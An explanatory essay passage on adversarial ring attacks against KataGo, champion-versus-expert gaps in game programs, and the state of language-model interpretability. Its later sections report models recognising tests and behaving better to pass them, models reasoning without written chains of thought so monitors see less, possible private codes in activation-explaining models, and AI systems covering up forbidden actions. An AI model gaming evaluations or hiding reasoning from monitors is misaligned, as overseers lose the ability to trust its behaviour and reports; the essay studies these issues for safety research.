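To find the cause, the researchers then built pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two. The ring was complete in one position and broken in the other, but the liberties and the best moves were the same. In two of these pairs, many versions of KataGo judged the two positions very differently, which is strong evidence that the ring itself causes the error.

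A few of the 256 channels in layer 26 of the network differed sharply between the two positions. The same channels also differed between the versions of KataGo from before and after it trained on rings. Moving a stone in a position where the ring was already broken produced no unusual difference in these channels.

This narrows down where to look for the source of the error, but it is only a correlation from a handful of positions. The researchers note that the error may start in an earlier layer. They did not test whether changing these channels would make KataGo judge the ring correctly, although others have run this kind of test on activations in Leela and the Sokoban network.

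Wu has suggested that the network may pass information about liberties from stone to stone along a group. In a ring, the information would return to where it started, and the network would count the same liberties again. If a ring has four liberties and the count goes round twice, the network would count eight and evaluate the group as safe. This would explain why KataGo is so confident, but the channel comparison doesn't test it, because a network could respond to rings without counting anything twice.

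KataGo's convolutional network might also have made rings difficult, because its layers mostly combine information from neighbouring points. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training a Go program with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, rates this program just below superhuman strength at 32,768 simulations. The original attack still worked on it, so convolution can't be the whole cause. The result is consistent with Wu's idea, since a transformer could learn the same faulty count.

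Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining cause is self-play. Both players are copies of the same network, so if it wrongly rates a ring as safe, it does so for both players, and the opponent has no reason to attack. Tesauro had wondered whether a program learning a game without dice might settle on a bad strategy that worked only against itself, and KataGo seems to have done something similar in one small area of Go. However, this explanation rests on ruling out others, and the transformer had also learned through self-play.

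### Attempts to repair it

Wu began retraining KataGo in December 2022. He spent hours selecting examples by hand, including the same group with different numbers of liberties. About 0.08 per cent of self-play games started from such positions. By May 2023 the original adversary won only 118 of 2,000 games against the network without search, and none of 400 when KataGo searched.

However, the researchers trained the adversary further against the retrained networks, and it started winning again with a slightly different ring. Wu added more positions, and Tseng and colleagues found new attacks on later versions. They also tried a more thorough defence of their own, training KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest adversary.

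| Defended version | Attack | KataGo's simulations | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Modified ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Modified ring | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Modified ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
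| After nine rounds | New adversary | 512 | 81% |

After the nine rounds, KataGo could beat every adversary it had trained against, but it could not beat the new adversary in the last row, which had not taken part in those rounds. This adversary took less than 5 per cent as much computation as the defended network, and it did worse when KataGo searched more.

The rings all look much the same to a person, who needs only one lesson to defend against them. The networks apparently learn something narrower from each set of examples. Some of KataGo's channels do respond to whether a ring is complete, so Tseng and colleagues' conclusion that Go programs fail to represent ring shapes at all seems too strong. The network may detect the ring but use that information incorrectly.

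In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason and then needs to capture one back, but it can't because Go's superko rule forbids repeating an earlier position. This happens even though KataGo's inputs mark the moves that the rule forbids. The attack does not involve rings. The explanation of the ring attack helped people predict that retrained versions would still have trouble with rings, but it did not help them predict the gift attack.

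The defences did increase the compute needed to attack KataGo. Wang and colleagues guess from early trends that, with much more training of this kind, exploiting it might take too much compute to be practical.

In August 2026 the KataGo project announced that it would switch self-play to transformer networks, which are stronger and more efficient than its older ones. The project's updates through September mention no test of these networks against ring attacks. The earlier transformer experiment gives little reason to expect the new design to solve the problem by itself, but the program in that experiment was weaker and had not trained on rings. It is therefore unclear how vulnerable the current version is.

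### Winning without knowing the rule

Nobody knows perfect play in Go, so finding KataGo's errors took either a trained adversary or expert analysis. In simpler games, researchers can check every move against the right answer. In Nim, the winning strategy is to write the pile sizes in binary and leave an even number of ones in every column. With piles of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), the middle column has a single one. The only winning move is to take two matches from the pile of 3, which leaves 001, 100 and 101 and makes every column even.

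The rule is short, but it is hard to learn from wins and losses because a partly correct version is almost useless. Suppose each pile has at most one match and whoever takes the last match wins. The player to move wins if the number of matches is odd. A player who cannot see one pile, which is equally likely to hold a match or be empty, can only guess who is winning. In chess, by contrast, a player who overlooks one pawn can usually still judge the position fairly well.

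Zhou and Riis (2022) argued that programs like AlphaZero may become champions at such games without becoming experts. An expert finds the right move in any position, including ones that its own games never reach, whereas a champion such as KataGo only has to win its games.

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, tested the distinction on Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns to choose a square on a grid and remove it along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the poisoned top-left corner loses. As in Nim, a player in a winning position has to leave the opponent in a lost one, and a solver can work out which positions are lost. It gives each position a number:

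g(position) = the smallest of 0, 1, 2, … that no position one move away has

If the available moves lead to positions numbered 0, 1 and 3, the current position is numbered 2. A position numbered 0 is lost for the player to move, and every other position has at least one move to a position numbered 0.

Researchers trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and Chomp and compared their moves with a solver's in 60 games. The moves agreed with the solver's 78.5 per cent of the time in Connect Four, 60.9 per cent on a 9 × 10 Chomp board and 47.4 per cent on a 10 × 11 board. Every game contained at least one mistake, and on both Chomp boards the first move was always a mistake. Some of the Connect Four "mistakes" may have been slower wins, because the solver gives faster wins a higher score.

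On square Chomp boards, the program matched the solver on every winning turn of the sample games. These boards also have a short winning rule: take the square diagonally next to the corner, leaving two equal arms, then copy on one arm whatever the opponent does on the other. Short rules can be easy or hard for self-play to find, so a rule's length is a poor guide to whether a program has learned it.

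Kong and colleagues also trained a version with the solver's answers added to its training data. On the 10 × 11 board, it played all 60 games perfectly but chose a right move in only 29 of 35 randomly generated positions. It is the clearest case of a champion that is not an expert, since anyone who judged it by its games would conclude that it had mastered Chomp.

Part of the problem seems to be the same as in KataGo. In 14.4 per cent of the lost positions that arose when the ordinary Connect Four program played itself, the player who should have lost won because the opponent failed to exploit the advantage. Training on such games leads the network to rate lost positions as good. The evidence comes from only two small games, and Kong and colleagues mostly measured agreement with a solver rather than strength against other players, so it is uncertain how strong these champions were.

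### Hand-built programs had blind spots too

Failures of this kind predate neural networks. Joel Benjamin spent months looking for positions that Deep Blue misplayed, and its team did not foresee that raising the king-safety terms would push the score to its limit. Bratko's hand-written endgame rules still contained errors after he had corrected them. People could read every rule in these systems, but they still found many of the faults by playing or testing.

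Readable knowledge helped more with fixing faults than with finding them. Deep Blue's team could trace a misjudged rook to a particular rule and change that rule. The same approach has worked on KataGo where people could state the missing knowledge exactly. One hand-written rule stopped the passing trick, and a hand-written routine that works out ladders for the network solved an old problem with ladders. For rings, Wu could supply only examples, and the network learned less from them than a beginner would.

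A fair comparison of how often learned and hand-written programs fail would require training an adversary against a strong hand-written engine, such as Stockfish before 2020, with as much computation as Wang and colleagues used against KataGo. Deep Blue never faced an opponent that could play millions of games just to find its mistakes.

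## Language models: does the evidence from games carry over?

Language models such as Anthropic's Claude learn mostly by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing, and their developers supply very little knowledge of the tasks they perform. DeepMind could give AlphaZero the rules of chess, but nobody can write down the rules of good medical advice. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeats a colleague's remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers set the conditions for growth but cannot predict the exact structure that results. In this respect, language models fit Sutton's essay at least as well as game programs do.

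The research methods also carry over. Leela's newer networks and most language models are transformers, so researchers can use probes, interventions and sparse features on both. The logit lens showed what Leela would play if it stopped at an early layer. A newer, related method for language models, the Jacobian lens, estimates how small changes in a layer's activations affect later layers, and uses this to list the words that the activations point towards. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that more reliably picks up the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, although they present this as a preliminary result.

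### What is different about language

AlphaZero's network contained many human concepts even though it was trained without any human games. A language model learns from text that people wrote, so researchers have even more reason to expect to find concepts they recognise in it.

Many language models also write out their reasoning in a "chain of thought" before they answer. AlphaGo could display only winning chances and an expected line of play, and Thompson's table only a number. A person or another model can read a chain of thought and look for an intention to misbehave. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call this a unique but fragile opportunity in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The written reasoning may differ from the calculation behind the answer.

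Language models are also harder to study because some of their tasks, such as writing a letter of condolence, have no agreed score. Every chess position has a correct result, even if nobody knows it, and a strong engine can usually stand in for it. Researchers could therefore collect thousands of puzzles in which Leela's network found the winning move and then dropped it, but they can't compile a similar list of condolence letters that a language model nearly got right.

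A chess position also contains no sign of whether anyone is testing the program. A language model can often detect from the wording of a task that it is probably a test, and may behave better because of it, which is a problem that researchers who study KataGo don't face.

### Amodei's race

Amodei describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and thinks interpretability is behind and may stay behind for too long. He wrote in 2025 that systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He expected interpretability to reliably diagnose problems in advanced models within five to ten years, so by his own estimates it would probably arrive too late.

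Amodei's best evidence is a comparison of how many concepts researchers have found in a model with how many he believes it contains. Early work on language models found that a few neurons had a clear meaning but most responded to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. The usual explanation was "superposition", in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Researchers then trained sparse features to separate the concepts. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, including one for hesitation and one for musical genres that express discontent. Amodei believes even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If Claude 3 Sonnet had a billion, Anthropic would have found about 3 per cent of them.

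Researchers have identified even fewer connections between features. When a model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, and Texas and "capital" together lead to Austin. BT4's checkmate on h7 was explained in the same way. Researchers had found only a small number of these circuits by hand, and Amodei expected there to be millions in a single model.

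These numbers support the claim that the explanation gap is wide, but they don't show whether it is growing. The billion figure is a guess, and a feature count is weak evidence of how much of a model's behaviour the features explain. BT4 also had many features, but many of their descriptions were too broad. Amodei wrote the essay to persuade companies and governments to spend more on closing the gap, and he does not argue that it has to widen.

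### Olah's curve

Amodei is repeating a remark by his colleague Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and a pioneer of interpretability research. Olah had suggested earlier that models do not simply get harder to interpret as they improve. Evan Hubinger described the idea in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), and Olah commented on the post that the summary was pretty accurate.

Olah thought that models become harder to understand, then easier, then harder again as they get stronger. A simple weighted sum is easy to understand because anyone can read its coefficients. More complicated models are harder to understand because, he thought, they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused approximations. As models get stronger still, their concepts become crisper and the models become easier to understand, with a second peak at around human-level performance.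 Beyond that, the concepts remain crisp but are increasingly alien to people, so the models become harder to understand again.

Shannon's formula belongs at the far left, on the first peak. AlphaZero's network would be in the valley early in training and climb out as human concepts became readable. The finished AlphaZero, Leela and KataGo should be on the last slope. When a commenter asked about AlphaGo Zero, Olah said he could only speculate. He guessed that it had abstractions human Go players lacked, and hoped people could still understand them with enough effort.

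The AlphaZero studies fit the predicted rise in interpretability better than the final decline. Probe accuracy for Stockfish's total score levelled off but did not fall. However, those probes tested only for human concepts, and a network could keep all of these while also learning alien ones. Schut and colleagues did find ideas that grandmasters had trouble putting into words, as we would expect if interpretability eventually declines.

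KataGo is harder to place on the curve. It plays far beyond the human level, but its mistake about rings of stones looks much more like one of Olah's confused concepts than a brilliant idea that people cannot follow. A single network may therefore be in the valley for one concept and past the second peak for another. The Sokoban network does not fit well either, because it is readable without being especially strong. Its small size and the simplicity of the game probably matter more than its position on the curve.

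Olah's own evidence came from image classifiers. He found clearer concepts in InceptionV1 than in AlexNet, an earlier and weaker model. The researcher Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post about a year later, thought this was weak support. He pointed out that human concepts are easy for humans to understand, but neuroscientists still can't recover them in detail from the wiring of a brain. He also noted that Go players had learned a lot from the moves of strong programs and, to his knowledge, nothing from looking inside them. The work on AlphaZero's concept vectors has since provided a partial counterexample in chess.

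*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026), by a former collaborator of Olah's, poses a much larger challenge to the explanation for the valley. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, whose last layer had seemed to contain almost no interpretable neurons. He made ordinary improvements to the network's design but kept its size and training data the same, and found that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were now easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had separate neurons for different kinds, but they did not mix unrelated things together. If this is right, the confusion came from flaws in the design and had little to do with a lack of capacity.

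Cammarata reports a similar change in language models. In 2023 an OpenAI project that he had started found that about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. In the much newer Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of the units he examined have one main function and another 7 per cent have two related ones, while 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

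The methods and standards changed along with the models, so the figures of 1.7 and 90 per cent are not directly comparable. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audits preliminary, and says the exact figures depend on what one counts as a single job. The tools can also affect how many jobs a neuron appears to have. A neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated jobs until he noticed that it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The earlier tool had examined only the text before each word.

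Shone and Dunlap (2026) also found neurons useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they used individual neurons to detect harmful text. This generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods.

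Even if nearly every neuron has an interpretable function, researchers still have to explain how the neurons work together. Those who studied the Sokoban network knew what most of its channels did but could not explain how it decided to switch between boxes. Still, Cammarata's results, if they hold up, remove one of the main reasons for thinking larger networks must be harder to interpret.

### Models that explain models

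People could not label a billion features by hand. Anthropic already uses AI systems to describe features automatically, and models might get better at explaining themselves and each other as they become more capable. Hubinger similarly argued that the final drop in interpretability on Olah's curve might disappear if the person interpreting the network had help from an AI system.

Been Kim and four colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a version of this in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. They distinguish "inspective" methods, which examine a network's internals, from a conversation in which the model works out what the user does and doesn't understand and adapts its explanations. One of their examples builds on the AlphaZero experiment, in which the four grandmasters saw only positions and lines of play. A version of AlphaZero that could talk might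 infer that a player understands sacrifices but has trouble with slow manoeuvres, choose puzzles just beyond the player's ability, and answer questions. It might also coin a name for a new concept so that the two could discuss it.

This is a proposal, and the chess tutor is hypothetical. Kim and colleagues accept that the approach would suit teaching better than safety checks, because a deceptive model could leave out what a developer needs to know. They suggest making deception harder by questioning the model while researchers change its activations, and comparing its answers with those changes.

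Conversations are also difficult to evaluate. The user's replies affect the explanation, so two people may come away with different explanations of the same model. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that a fluent explanation need not reflect the calculation that produced the output. For example, a tutor program attached to a chess engine could give a sensible reason for a bishop move even if the engine selected the move for unrelated reasons. A player might still learn some chess from that explanation, but it wouldn't help a developer understand the engine.

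A newer method starts from the activations and so avoids relying on what the model chooses to say. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model to work as a pair:

1. The researchers record the target model's activations at one point in a text.
2. The first copy receives these numbers and writes a description of them in ordinary language.
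3. The second copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers.
4. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original.

Suppose the target is reading a message from someone who mentions night shifts and patients. If its activations contain a guess that the writer is a nurse, a description that includes the guess should allow a better reconstruction than one without it. The descriptions did reveal information like this, including users' occupations, and they became more informative during training in all three Claude models the researchers tested.

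Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. The descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't mention this in its output. The researchers confirmed such findings with other methods. In a separate test, AI agents investigated a model that its developers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with the descriptions did better than agents without them, and could succeed even when they couldn't see the data used to misalign the model.

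The weak point is step 4, which rewards a close reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training directly rewards a description for being true or readable. The two copies could in principle develop a private code, in which a phrase helps the second copy rebuild the numbers but misleads a person who takes it literally. A forum post, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the description, and that the first copy may describe thoughts that the target never had. The independent checks answer this for the published cases, but new cases still need to be checked.

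This method is still the most direct challenge so far to the premise that explanation cannot grow as fast as capability. Both copies start with the target's abilities, so a stronger model also supplies a stronger translator. A proper test would check the descriptions against separately established facts about the activations, and measure their accuracy across a series of increasingly capable models. Improvement during the translator's training is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the descriptions stay accurate as models become more capable.

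### Explanations for a particular purpose

Some researchers have concluded that the field was pursuing the wrong goal. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse features, hoping they would provide a readable version of any activation. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that a nearly complete account of a network still seems far out of reach, though they can't rule it out. The successes they see came from partial understanding that was good enough for a given task.

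Their main example is a set of Anthropic tests for misaligned behaviour that stopped working on a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model unexpectedly scored 0 per cent because it had become better at recognising the tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Researchers found a direction in the activations associated with this awareness and subtracted it, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. They could do this without knowing how the model recognised a test, because they only needed to find where the result of that recognition was in its activations.

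The 8 per cent is a rough figure. The intervention only partly removed the awareness, so the true rate could be higher. Subtracting a direction may also change other things, as it seemed to when researchers made Leela's network less cautious. But a simple intervention was enough to show that the 0 per cent was plainly wrong.

Neel Nanda and the team he leads now judge their work by how well it does on tasks with a measurable result. They had expected probes built on sparse features to work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but they mostly did not. The team say they learned more from such failures than from months of improving how closely sparse features reproduced the original activations, because nobody knew how close was close enough. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda described himself as a convert to probes, a "really boring technique" that works.

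One objection in the comments on the post is that scientists can seldom say in advance what a fundamental discovery will be good for. Newton and Darwin would have done badly if they had needed to show progress on a practical task within ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* similarly complains that the surviving research will be whatever scored higher than a simpler method, whether or not it led to understanding.

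Partial tools work well when somebody already suspects a problem, but the evidence from games suggests that developers who rely on partial explanations also need a way to find failures they haven't thought of. Anthropic knew something was odd because a score suddenly fell to zero, whereas nobody suspected that KataGo misjudged rings until an adversary exploited the flaw. On the other hand, Michie, with his human window, asked for a usable explanation rather than a complete one, and the description of the ring attack was only a sentence long.

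### Priorities at the end of 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim to fully understand a network's mechanisms by dividing it into readable components and describing how they interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months, and on research that describes what models are doing at a less detailed level.

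Work on translating activations into text is going better. These tools are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on deployed models, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. In 2025 Amodei set the company a goal of being able to detect most problems in its models by 2027. A few weeks before 2027 began, its researchers had useful tools but were still some way from that goal.

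The change of plan is evidence that complete accounts are hard to produce, since it comes from one of the groups that tried longest, but it is weaker evidence that they are impossible. Lindsey also gives reasons unrelated to difficulty, such as the need to investigate cases in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. A team with urgent work may postpone a project that it still thinks could succeed. Cammarata had argued only two months earlier that the prospects for understanding networks were far better than he had feared.

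Part of the urgency is that models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra did this with problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models reached about six minutes at most. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI found that models with better initial training on text are also better at working without written reasoning, and it expects written reasoning to become a less reliable guide as models grow. Language models' advantage over game networks may therefore shrink.

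### A proof that a computer has checked

In mathematics, people can sometimes be certain that a language model is right. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, was ready a day after the models found the proof, and OpenAI published both versions later that month.

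Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof or know anything about its activations. People must still check that the statement in Lean is the conjecture they care about, but this is much less work than checking the argument. Thompson's table gave chess players the same kind of certainty about the queen against rook endgame.

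Understanding the proof takes more. A mathematician who understands it can identify the essential steps, say what would go wrong without a particular assumption, and judge whether the method might solve a different problem. A proof is a better starting point than an endgame table because it contains reasons as well as results. But it can still be too long for a reader to follow, as the shortest complete argument for a Deep Blue move would be. This result implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The conjecture is about how little room is needed to turn a needle, and people had already proved the three-dimensional case themselves in 2025, so mathematicians can look for ideas that the two proofs share.

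Someone who understood every line of a model's proof might still not know how the model came up with it. The proof does not record why the model tried one approach before another, which ideas it took from its training data, or how close it came to abandoning the right approach. Published proofs by people usually leave this out too. Researchers would have to look for this information in the model's written reasoning, if that is faithful, and in its activations.

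This last kind of explanation is optional for the mathematics, because the theorem is equally true without it. It matters to a developer who wants to predict which problems the model will fail on, or who has to rely on the same model where no tool like Lean can check its output. Lean can confirm a proof about waves, but it can't check whether a model's medical advice is sound or whether the model gave it for the reasons it stated.
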